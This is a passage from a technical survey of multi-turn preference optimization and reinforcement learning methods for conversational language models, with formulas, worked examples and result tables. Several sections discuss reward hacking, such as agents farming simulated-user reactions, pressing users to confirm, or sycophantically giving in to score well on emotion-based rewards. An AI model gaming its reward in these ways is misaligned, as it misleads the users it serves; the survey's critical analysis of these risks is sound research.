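The first algorithm, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO), raises the probability of replies that do well against the current policy. The second, Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO), also accounts for how the opponent is changing, by replacing the latest win rate with twice that rate minus the previous one. If a style won 60% against the previous policy and 55% against the current one, MPO uses 55%, while OMPO assumes the trend will continue and uses 50%. In a circular game, this makes the policy less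 likely to keep moving toward a style that is already losing its advantage.

OMPO needs fewer updates than MPO to come within ε of the equilibrium, meaning that no rival can gain more than ε. The bound on the number of updates grows with 1/ε² for MPO and 1/ε for OMPO, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100 for MPO and by ten for OMPO. In ten randomly generated grid worlds, small enough to calculate everything exactly, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO needed about 2,000. The journal version, *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2026), presents OMPO as the main method and gives the same convergence rate for it.

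For conversations, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds, using a small model called PairRM to supply the preferences. GPT-4o mini then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench-101, a set of multi-turn conversations. The average rose from 6.22 to 6.73 with MPO and 6.78 with OMPO, a difference of only 0.05 points between the two methods. The best competing method, SPPO, which judges only complete conversations, reached 6.58, while repeated DPO peaked at 6.36 in the first round and fell to 5.39 by the third. In the two categories that test interactivity, OMPO gained about a third of a point over the original model, which was less than a turn-by-turn version of DPO gained.

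The experiment also provides little evidence about planning ahead, because Wu and colleagues saved computation by estimating the value of a reply from comparisons at that turn only. When they included later turns, results improved slightly in the first two rounds but ended up about the same.

### What the proofs leave open for large networks

A language model can't use a table with one entry per reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens, even before counting the transcripts they might follow. A neural network instead computes all the probabilities from the same weights, so an update that improves the reply to one student may worsen the reply to another. Both proofs rely on updates that don't interfere in this way.

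The experiments also didn't use the exact algorithms in the proofs. Lang and colleagues estimated Q-values with a second network and left out the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. They argue that the pull towards the reference policy provides enough stability, but expect restoring the term to help. Wu and colleagues dropped the later turns from Q and replaced a normalising constant with a rough guess. These shortcuts may be reasonable, but the theorems don't cover them. MTPO-τ and plain MTPO converge to the same equilibrium, so the theorems also don't explain why MTPO-τ beat plain MTPO in 56% of comparisons.

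Both proofs also take the preferences as given, but in practice the preferences come from a learned model that can be wrong. Lang and colleagues found some evidence that such errors matter. When they trained on single-turn preferences, Nash-MD, a single-turn method that seeks the equilibrium, lost 63% of comparisons to ordinary RLHF. They attribute this to an inaccurate single-turn preference model, which Nash-MD followed more closely while RLHF stayed nearer to the reference policy. If so, getting closer to equilibrium helps only when the preference model is good.

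### Conversations of different lengths

MTPO and OMPO have to generate new conversations throughout training. DPO avoids this by learning from a fixed set of pairs, but its Z terms cancel only when both replies follow the same prompt. When two whole conversations are compared, the later replies follow different transcripts, so their Z terms differ and remain in the loss.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, remove the normalising constants in two steps. First, they change the KL penalty so that it compares how often two policies reach each combination of transcript and reply, rather than how they reply to a given transcript. Every turn then has the same constant Z, but each turn contributes a copy of log Z, so comparing a three-turn conversation with a five-turn one leaves two copies uncancelled. Second, they use length normalisation,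 which replaces each conversation's total reward with a weighted average over its turns. Each conversation then contributes exactly one copy of log Z, and the two copies cancel.

The resulting loss, called DMPO, looks like the DPO loss with a weight for each turn:

loss = −log σ(β · Σ φ(t, T₁) · log[π(yₜ | xₜ) / π₀(yₜ | xₜ)] − β · Σ φ(t, T₂) · log[π(yₜ′ | xₜ′) / π₀(yₜ′ | xₜ′)])

φ(t, T) = (γᵗ − γᵀ) / (1 − γᵀ)

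The first sum covers the T₁ turns of the preferred conversation, and the second the T₂ turns of the rejected one. Turn numbering starts at t = 0, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and five turns, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As γ approaches zero, only the first turn counts and DMPO becomes DPO.

Averaging changes the assumption about what people prefer. Under the new loss, three good turns are worth as much as five equally good ones. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object that Shi and colleagues normalise to remove Z without rigorously proving that this is valid. Shi and colleagues themselves call the loss a good approximation, because the ideal solution may not correspond to any policy when each transcript contains all the earlier ones.

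In the DMPO experiments, models shopped on a simulated website, carried out school science experiments in a text-based world, or did household chores in another. None of these tasks involved conversations with users. The environments follow fixed rules, whereas users can lose patience. A program calculates the score, for example from how well a purchase matches the request. Preferred examples came from experts and rejected ones from the model. With Llama-2-7B, DMPO scored 0.701 on the shopping task and ETO, which applies the ordinary DPO loss to whole sequences, scored 0.698. The gap was larger on familiar science tasks, 0.724 to 0.685. When the rejected examples included repetitive or meaningless text, DMPO usually beat DPO, though not on familiar household tasks. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses DMPO to train models that work on a computer's command line, a similar setting, and also takes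 its preferences from automatic scores.

Ma and colleagues tested DMPO in dialogue using SOTOPIA, where two models play characters with private goals, such as the two sides of a negotiation, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well each character achieves its goal. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talked to a copy of itself, DMPO scored 8.28 and ETO 8.29, both above the 7.95 of single-turn DPO. With GPT-4o as the partner, DMPO scored 8.00 and ETO 8.02. Training on whole conversations helped here, but length normalisation made no visible difference. The emphasis on early turns may even be a drawback in dialogue, because the reply that uses the user's answer to a question comes late and gets a low weight.

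### Can anyone judge a whole conversation reliably?

All these methods need a person or a model to decide which of two conversations is better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, point out that people find this much slower and harder than comparing two replies, so common preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs or of conversations that differ only in the last reply. These datasets give a reward model few examples of differences that build up over several turns.

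MUSIC creates such differences automatically. It makes two copies of the opening turns of an existing conversation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro continues each copy for up to five more turns, playing both the user and the assistant. In the good copy, the assistant answers the user. In the bad copy, it first invents a related but different request, then writes a good answer to that instead. The invented request doesn't appear in the transcript, so the assistant seems to miss the point slightly at every turn.

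Li and colleagues added 31,000 such pairs to about 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn comparisons, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%. The new pairs therefore did not harm single-turn judgement overall, but this result does not show whether the model became better at judging conversations.

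Li and colleagues had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and let a reward model choose one. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC model to those guided by a model trained without the extra pairs, and the gap generally grew with the number of candidates. But Gemini had also written the training pairs, so the MUSIC model may have learned Gemini's preferences. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking the results against human judgements.

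The pairs may also be too easy. Every reply in the bad copy is faulty on its own, so a reward model could identify the worse conversation from any one of them, even though the difference between the copies extends over several turns. The simulated user may also repeat a question that the assistant failed to answer, which would also reveal the worse conversation. A harder test would pair two conversations in which every reply looks reasonable, but only one user gets what they came for.

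## Proofs and experiments on crediting single turns

The credit assignment problem, of telling which replies earned a final score, is easy to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that several newer experiments build on. The model holds a group of conversations from the same opening, each conversation k receives a final score R(k), and training compares the scores:

advantage(k) = (R(k) − group mean) / group standard deviation

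A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the model wrote in a conversation, and a negative one lowers it. If one of four conversations scores 1 and the others 0, the successful one gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Every turn of the successful conversation gets the same 1.73, including a wrong answer that the model corrected later. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

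GRPO takes less compute because it uses the group mean instead of a second network to predict scores, like the one in MTPO. Later methods are designed to credit individual turns without that extra compute, or without running a user simulator during training.

### Training on another model's transcripts

The simplest workaround treats a long conversation as a single-turn problem: developers take a stored transcript up to the user's last message and train only the final reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, argue that this fails because another model wrote the earlier turns. The trained model learns to continue that model's conversations, but in use it has to continue its own. Statisticians call this mismatch in inputs covariate shift.

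Suppose the stored transcripts come from a model that always asks which Cambridge the user means. The new model then practises giving a forecast after the user has named the city. It has not been trained on the first reply, so in use it may guess the city instead of asking. If it guesses wrong, its second reply follows a mistake that never came up in training. Each further mistake takes the conversation further from the training data.

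### Two continuations from the same point

In Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, the current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then writes two replies, y and y′, to the same transcript s, and continues the conversation to the end after each one. A reward model gives the two finished conversations scores R and R′.

R − R′ is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two Q-values. R is one random draw whose average is the Q-value of y, the same holds for R′ and y′, and the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. The estimate from a single pair may still be far from the true difference.

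In the Cambridge example, asking scores 0.9 if the conversation succeeds and −0.1 if it fails, because the question itself costs 0.1. Answering at once scores 1 or 0. The possible pairs are:

| Outcome | Share of pairs | Score after asking minus score after answering |
|---|---|---|
| Only asking succeeds | 45% | +0.9 |
| Both succeed | 45% | −0.1 |
| Both fail | 5% | −0.1 |
| Only answering succeeds | 5% | −1.1 |

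The average difference is 0.3, the gap between the Q-values of 0.8 and 0.5, but asking scores higher in only 45% of pairs. A method such as DPO, which records only which continuation won, would therefore train the model to answer at once. REFUEL instead uses the size of the difference.

To turn these differences into an update, Gao and colleagues look for a policy with high Q-values that stays close to the current policy πₜ:

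maximise: average Q(s, y) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ πₜ)

The step size η sets how far the policy may move. The solution has the same form as the one behind DPO:

πₜ₊₁(y | s) = πₜ(y | s) · exp(η · Q(s, y)) / Z(s)

Both replies follow the same transcript, so they share the same Z(s). Taking logarithms and subtracting one reply's equation from the other's removes it:

(1/η) · (log[πₜ₊₁(y | s) / πₜ(y | s)] − log[πₜ₊₁(y′ | s) / πₜ(y′ | s)]) = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

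This avoids the difficulty that Shi and colleagues faced when comparing whole conversations. REFUEL replaces the unknown right-hand side with the observed score difference and trains the new policy π by least squares:

loss = ((1/η) · (log[π(y | s) / πₜ(y | s)] − log[π(y′ | s) / πₜ(y′ | s)]) − (R − R′))²

Least squares fits the average of noisy targets, so with enough pairs the noise should cancel out. The language model stores the estimated differences in Q, so no second network is needed.

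With a step size of 2 and a gap of 0.3, the odds of asking rise by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model that asked 20% of the time would then ask about 31% of the time. If the gap stayed the same, a second round would raise that to 45%.

Gao and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies produced over T rounds performs nearly as well as any comparison policy the training data cover. Part of the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the rest depends on the regression error. Coverage means that the model already produces the comparison policy's transcripts and replies reasonably often. If the model almost never asks which Cambridge the user means, few pairs will contain the question, and the guarantee becomes very weak. The experimenter must also be able to return the user to an earlier point in the conversation, which is easy with a simulated user but impossible with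 a person, who would remember the first version.

### REFUEL's results turn by turn

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns in which Llama-3.1-70B played the user. The conversations started from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning and general chat prompts. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original Llama-3-8B on 500 test prompts, after each of the five turns.

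The table shows the percentage of comparisons won. The methods in the last four rows start from Llama-3-8B and use the same type of regression loss. They differ in whether training covers only the last turn or any turn, and in whether the earlier turns come from stored transcripts or from the model itself.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
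| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.8 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| Last turn, stored transcripts | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last turn, own transcripts | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, stored transcripts | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, own transcripts (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

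Gao and colleagues emphasise that their 8-billion-parameter REFUEL model beats Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations. Its win rate is 4.2 points higher at turn 4 and 3.2 points higher at turn 5, but its average win rate is lower, at 56.6% against 61.2%. With 500 test conversations, the standard error is about 2.2 points for each win rate and about 3 points for the difference between two independent win rates. Both leads could therefore be chance, as could REFUEL's average lead of 1.2 points over Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model of the same size that had no REFUEL training.

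The evidence for covariate shift is stronger. The model trained on the last turn of stored transcripts falls from 60.0% at the first turn to 48.4% at the fifth, 10 points below REFUEL. Its average rises by 2.7 points when it trains on its own transcripts instead, by the same amount when it trains on any turn, and by 5.1 points with both changes. With RLOO, another reinforcement learning method, training on any turn of stored transcripts averaged 50.2%, while training on the last turn of the model's own transcripts averaged 48.0%. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that using the model's own transcripts consistently beats using stored ones therefore doesn't hold for every algorithm they tested.

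A second experiment used fixed lists of user messages from existing datasets, so the model's earlier replies stayed in the conversation but couldn't influence what the user said next. On UltraInteract, REFUEL beat the untrained model 79.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for last-turn training on the model's own transcripts and 34.4% for training on any turn of stored transcripts. Last-turn training on stored transcripts got the highest score from the reward model, 0.93 compared with 0.87 for REFUEL, but a different judge preferred it in only 70.4% of comparisons, so the gain in reward score did not bring a matching gain in win rate.

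### Single-turn training with a predicted outcome as the reward

Real users can't replay a conversation, but a company with a deployed assistant has records of how its conversations ended. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, use such records to turn multi-turn training into a series of ordinary single-turn problems. They have called the method Iterative PPO, then Iterative GRPO, and now IterPO. Each round has four steps:

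1. Deploy the current model and log its conversations with their outcomes.
2. Label every reply with the final score of its conversation, multiplied by 0.9 for each further turn the conversation took. A reply two turns before a successful end gets 0.81.
3. Train a reward model to predict these labels from the transcript and the reply. Its prediction is an estimate of the Q-value.
4. Run standard GRPO on single replies with this prediction as the reward, then deploy the improved model.

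In the fourth step, the model can try many replies to a logged transcript without anyone having to continue the conversation, because the predicted Q-value stands in for the rest of it.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this can work. A reply's Q-value here is the expected result of giving that reply and then following the old policy for the rest of the conversation. Suppose that, for every transcript, the new policy's replies have an average Q-value at least as high as the old policy's. Then switching to the new policy for only the first turn can't lower the expected result. Neither can switching for the second turn as well, and so on to the end of the conversation, so the new policy is at least as good overall.

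The condition has to hold for every transcript, including those that only the new policy tends to produce. The logs contain few of these, so covariate shift is again a risk, and the predicted Q-values may be wrong for them. Frequent redeployment limits these errors. Jiang and colleagues also warn about models that nearly always respond in the same way, since their logs contain little information about alternatives. They suggest varying features such as tone and length, but the labels would then describe a different policy and need a correction.

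The experiments tested IterPO on six simulated negotiations. Qwen-2.5-7B played both sides, but only one side was trained. Each of the four rounds used 400 conversations. The scores in the table are for new scenarios and fall by 10% with each extra turn. "Single-turn GRPO" rewards each reply only for its immediate result, so in these games only the reply that closes the deal earns a reward.

| Negotiation | Untrained | Single-turn GRPO | IterPO | Best other method |
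|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist (sale price) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Ultimatum (splitting money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Deal or No Deal (dividing items) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Job Interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Alliance (project terms) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

IterPO scored highest in five of the six games, but its lead over single-turn GRPO is tiny in Craigslist and well within the spread of the three training runs in Ultimatum. The lead is clear in Alliance and fairly clear in Deal or No Deal. In Deal or No Deal and Job Interview, the trained model learned to trade things worth less to it for things worth more. In the other four games, including Alliance, it mainly learned to reach an acceptable proposal sooner, which the discount rewards. Final deals improved in all six games even without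 the discount.

*Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, the version that used the name Iterative GRPO, reports success in simulated sales conversations. Both sets of results come from simulated partners, although the method's main appeal is that it could learn from real ones. Jiang and colleagues propose running it through a series of A/B tests that track outcomes such as purchases, which are easy to log but aren't always what the customer needed.

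### Credit from the conversation itself

Three methods from 2026 take a signal from each turn of the training conversation and combine it with GRPO or a similar algorithm. They don't replay conversations or train a model to predict Q-values. FACA uses the simulated user's next message. CTC-GRPO, the training method that comes with the EIBench benchmark, uses changes in the simulated user's emotions. MICA, whose code repository is named MAPO, uses an LLM judge's estimate of how far the user still is from feeling supported.

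The table compares each method with GRPO training that uses only a total score for the conversation. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

| Method | Model | Before reinforcement learning | Total score only | With turn-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACA | Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| FACA | Qwen3-14B | 25.4 | 42.5 | 52.7 |
| CTC-GRPO | Qwen3-8B | −22.4 | −4.9 | 22.4 |
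| MICA | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| MICA | Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| MICA | Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| MICA | Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

The EIBench and MICA papers lead with the gain over the untrained model, 44.8 points for CTC-GRPO and 42.5 for MICA on Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary training on the total score accounts for 17.5 and 12.5 of those points.

### The user's next message

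Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, work with customer-service agents that use software tools, for example to change a flight booking. A program checks the final state of the database, so the outcome score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For turn-level credit they use the simulated user's reaction. With each message, the simulator also outputs a private label for what the user is doing, which the agent never sees. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing one's mind counts as −1, and vague messages count as 0. The credit for a turn is:

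advantage(turn) = advantage(outcome) + 0.5 · advantage(reaction)

The reaction advantage compares the user's reaction with reactions at the same turn number in the group's other conversations. In the Cambridge example, a clarifying question that gets an answer earns +1, and a wrong guess that the user disputes earns −1. A wrong guess also earns +1 if the user accepts it without noticing the error, and only the outcome score can correct that.

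Zhao and colleagues used the same simulator, training data and starting model for FACA and its baseline, and ran each three times. FACA raised the average score over nine sets of test tasks by 5.9 points for the 8B model and 10.2 points for the 14B model. To check that the content of the reactions mattered, they assigned each reaction to the wrong turn or randomised its sign. In single runs of these two versions, the average fell from 39.4 with correctly aligned reactions to 33.9 and 32.7 respectively, slightly below the 34.7 from outcome-only training.

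Most of the gain comes from the two telecom sets, where the 14B model rose from 26% to 84% and from 51% to 83%. On the other seven sets, the average gain is 2.7 points for the 8B model and 0.4 for the 14B model. Zhao and colleagues point out that in telecom tasks the user has to change settings on their own phone and report what happened, so the user's next message shows whether the instruction worked. In airline and retail tasks, the user often can't tell whether the agent did the right thing. The benchmark's limit on errors also contributes to the gain. In one telecom set, the FACA-trained 14B model solved 73 tasks that the baseline didn't, and in 68 of them the baseline had used up its allowance of errors.

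An agent could exploit this signal by asking for details one at a time, since each answer can earn another +1, or by pressing the user to confirm. The label for changing one's mind also penalizes the agent when a user simply has a new preference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a change may have nothing to do with the agent's reply. They cap the weight of the reaction at 0.5 to keep the verified outcome dominant. But in 39% of the groups for the 8B model and 31% for the 14B model, the conversations either all succeeded or all failed. The outcome advantage is zero in those groups, so the model learns only from the reaction.

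### A simulated user's emotions

In Zhu, Huang and colleagues' *EIBench* (2026), a language model plays a user and keeps two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. The 2,222 scenarios cover comforting someone, staying firm under pressure, regaining trust after a mistake and building rapport. The final result, from −100 to +100, depends on how far the two scores moved from their starting values towards preset values for success or failure.

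For turn-level credit, CTC-GRPO uses the change after each reply:

r = ½ · (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ · (rise in relationship / 100)

advantage(turn) = advantage(outcome) + 15 · (r − average r in this conversation)

If a reply lowers negative emotion by 10 and raises the relationship score by 6, r is 0.08. If the average r for the conversation is 0.02, the reply gains a bonus of 15 × (0.08 − 0.02) = 0.9, about as much as a typical outcome advantage. Subtracting the average makes the bonuses sum to zero over the conversation, so they shift credit between turns without changing the total. Without this subtraction, Qwen3-8B scored 10.0 instead of 22.4.

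A clarifying question does poorly under this formula because it may leave the user's mood unchanged and receive less reward than the average turn. If the question makes a much better reply possible later, only the outcome term can reward it for that.

The same simulator plays the user, supplies the turn-level signal and determines the final score, so a model can do well by learning what that simulator rewards. Zhu and colleagues checked this by replacing Qwen3-Max, the simulator used in training, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The trained 8B model's score fell from 22.4 to 16.6, still far above its starting point of −23.7. A trained 32B model scored 28.7 with Qwen3-Max, more than any of the 15 existing models in the benchmark, but 18.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would put it behind seven of them. The gains were therefore partly specific to the training simulator.

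People also compared the 15 existing models, making more than 4,000 judgements of which of two models handled a scenario better. Their ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek's. Zhu and colleagues calculated these figures after removing each simulator's own model, which it tended to favour. The agreement supports using the benchmark to rank models, but training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, and the comparison didn't include the trained models.

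The scenarios about staying firm show most clearly how a model could game the score. The formula includes the user's mood and the relationship, but not whether the assistant kept to its boundary. A sycophantic assistant might therefore score well by giving in to please the user, though the simulator's instructions may discourage this. CTC-GRPO raised the 8B model's score on these scenarios from −21.4 to 0.2, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from tactful refusals.

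### Immediate and delayed effects together

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, also train models to give emotional support, but they credit each reply for what happens later in the conversation. An LLM judge scores the user's unmet needs to be understood, to be comforted and to get help moving forward. The three scores form a point, and its distance from zero measures how much support the user still lacks. The reward for a turn is the reduction in that distance. If the needs go from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 3, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 4.24 and the reward is 0.76.

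MICA combines two advantages with equal weight. One compares the turn's immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all turns in all conversations in the group. The other adds up the rewards from this turn to the end, discounted by 5% per turn, and compares the sum with the sums at the same turn number in the other conversations. A question that has no immediate benefit but leads to better support later can earn credit through the second advantage.

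Unlike REFUEL, MICA compares replies to different transcripts. Suppose two conversations both start at a distance of 10, and after four turns one is at 2 and the other at 8. If they end at 0 and 3, the distance falls by another 2 in the first and another 5 in the second. The fifth reply in the second conversation therefore gets more credit from the delayed part, although the first user was better off throughout. Training on the model's own conversations doesn't remove this bias.

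Most of MICA's improvement over GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B came from rewarding turns separately, and less came from mixing the two advantages. GRPO scored 28.2, a simpler baseline that used only the immediate rewards of single turns scored 50.3, and MICA scored 58.2. Across the four models, MICA beat the simpler baseline by 4.6 to 7.9 points.

A model trained this way can't gain much by upsetting the user and then comforting them, because the loss and the recovery roughly cancel. It could still learn phrases that the judge scores as empathetic. Zhang and colleagues trained with three different judges and found that the final scores differed by at most 2.7 points. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but different language models may favor the same phrases. Gains on other tests were much smaller. Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.5 points on EMPA, the benchmark whose scoring system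 MICA uses in training, but only 1.3 points on EQ-Bench and 2.7 on EmoBench.

Adding up signals also lets a good score on one make up for a bad score on another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents with a simulated patient, combines turn-level and conversation-level advantages subject to a safety veto. A veto could stop a soothing tone from making up for dangerous advice, if the system detects the danger.

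## Experiments that train assistants on simulated users

In most of these experiments, a language model played the user during both training and testing, so a good result may not carry over to real people.

### Scoring a reply by its simulated future

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to find out what a user wants before doing the work. Their method scores each possible reply by simulating what would follow:

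1. The model writes several candidate replies to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It knows the user's goal and imitates the style of the user's earlier messages. The two models continue the conversation from each candidate for up to w more turns.
3. Each continued conversation gets a score, and the average over a candidate's continuations becomes that candidate's score.
4. Training makes high-scoring candidates more likely, for example by running DPO on pairs of better and worse candidates.

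The score of a conversation has three parts:

score = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement

Task success measures how closely the final document, program or answer matches a reference. The second part is a penalty that grows with the amount of text the user has to read or write, at a rate set by λ, up to 1. An LLM judge rates engagement from 0 to 1. The average in step 3 estimates the Q-value of the reply but ignores everything after w turns.

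In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One reply gives complete code that also removes common words, which the user never requested. The other reply asks about such choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the complete code higher. Both replies score zero on task success alone, because the code is wrong and the clarifying question contains no code. The clarifying question scores much higher when two or three simulated turns are added to the conversation.

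### CollabLLM's results in simulation

The table compares the version trained with online DPO, where the current model generates the candidates, with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to ask questions. GPT-4o-mini also simulated the user in these tests.

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
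| Code: pass rate on tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths: correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. In maths, four points means eight more correct answers on 200 problems, which could be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings of interactivity rose much more, but the training reward includes a similar rating. The trained model used 8% to 18% fewer tokens per conversation than the prompted one.

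The evidence for looking ahead comes from the document task. Wu and colleagues trained models with windows of one, two and three simulated turns, and all of them did better than models trained on immediate rewards. One of those immediate rewards combined the same three parts without simulated turns, so the improvement came from the simulation and not just from a richer score. Longer windows generally helped, but the researchers used two turns to save computation.

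They also tested the coding model on ambiguous and unambiguous questions from another domain. After training, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, training improves the model's choices overall only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. The simulated user may have encouraged needless questions, since each one adds only a few tokens.

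### How simulated users differ from real ones

A simulated user that is too easy to work with makes an assistant look better than it is. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, measured this effect on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of the tasks with real users. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, the agent completed between 82.4% and 84.4%. Small Qwen models not trained to play users had the opposite effect, lowering the success rate by 15 or 16 points.

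One task shows where the extra success may come from. The instructions describe a private person who wants to change an order to a cheaper desk lamp and avoids sharing information unless necessary. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode before giving them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, simulating the same user, gave both as soon as the agent asked.

Simulated users can also notice errors that real users miss. In a recorded conversation, an assistant told someone learning English that it had corrected two missing commas, but the corrected sentences contained no new commas. The learner thanked it and moved on. When asked to write the learner's next message, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all pointed out the inconsistency. Such simulated users would correct an assistant more often in training than real users would, and would give it little practice with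 errors that nobody notices.

A simulated user's patience is harder to measure. Real users sometimes give up, but Laban and colleagues' simulated user never does. The closest measure of patience in Phan and colleagues' tests is how users react when the agent makes a mistake, including whether they express dissatisfaction. On a scale where 100 means the simulator's average behavior matches that of real users, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 83, compared with a human reference of 94.

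The evidence that simulated users are too uniform is less direct. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) argue that a role-playing model reacts to a given reply almost the same way each time, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained with such a model could therefore learn to handle only a narrow range of conversations. They support this by testing how well trained assistants perform with other simulators.

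### Profiles, hidden thoughts and difficult behavior

Two simulators from 2026 are attempts to fix these problems. For *MUSE*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started from 9,776 Chinese conversations in six areas, including medicine, law and customer service. They wanted a profile of each user that would let a model reproduce that user's side of the conversation.

A single summary tends to lose the order in which a user reveals things. One user, a lawyer, asked for scripts for promotional videos, criticized the first attempts, and only later mentioned a case in which he had helped a friend recover 20,000 yuan in unpaid wages. The first profile listed the case as background, so a simulator would probably mention it immediately. MUSE therefore has a model act out the profile, compares the simulated conversation with the real one, and rewrites the profile to reduce the differences. After two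 rounds, the lawyer's profile listed the case as something to hold back until the right moment.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to predict the user's messages from the profile and the conversation. In a final stage, a reward model scored each simulated message for human likeness, consistency with the profile and coherence. Reinforcement learning then raised the average score over whole conversations. The reward model gave exactly the same score as human experts in 83% of cases, compared with 43% before its training.

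Over whole conversations, MUSE averaged 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4o. Without the reinforcement learning stage, MUSE scored 0.68, slightly below the untrained Qwen3-8B. These scores reward coherence, progress towards the goal and obedience to the profile, all of which real users often lack. The comparison includes no score for real users, so a higher number may mean a more orderly user rather than a more realistic one. The same model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the profiles and judged messages. Liu and colleagues didn't report training an assistant with MUSE.

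MIMESIS simulates the user's unspoken thoughts as well as their messages. Phan and colleagues first trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 21.2 million examples of what a user wrote next. This taught the models to sound like users, but they largely stopped reasoning before they answered. On one role-play test, a 9B model's accuracy fell from 61% to 26%. The researchers then used ThoughtTrace, a collection of 2,155 conversations in which people explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. The simulator learned to write a private thought before each message, and the final 9B model scored 63% on the same test.

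The explanations also revealed behavior that conversation logs hide. GPT-5.6 searched them for ways in which users make an assistant's job harder, and Phan and colleagues grouped the results into 13 types. The most common by far was judging a reply by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements late and refusing to answer a clarifying question. The simulator practised these in customer-service scenarios, with this reward:

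reward = (2 · behavior shown + 1.5 · good timing + naturalness + 0.5 · consistency with the scenario) / 5

The simulator gets half the reward if it announces the behavior instead of showing it, for example by writing "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". In a third of the scenarios, the user behaves normally. Consistency has little weight, so a simulated user who contradicts the facts of the scenario could still score 0.9.

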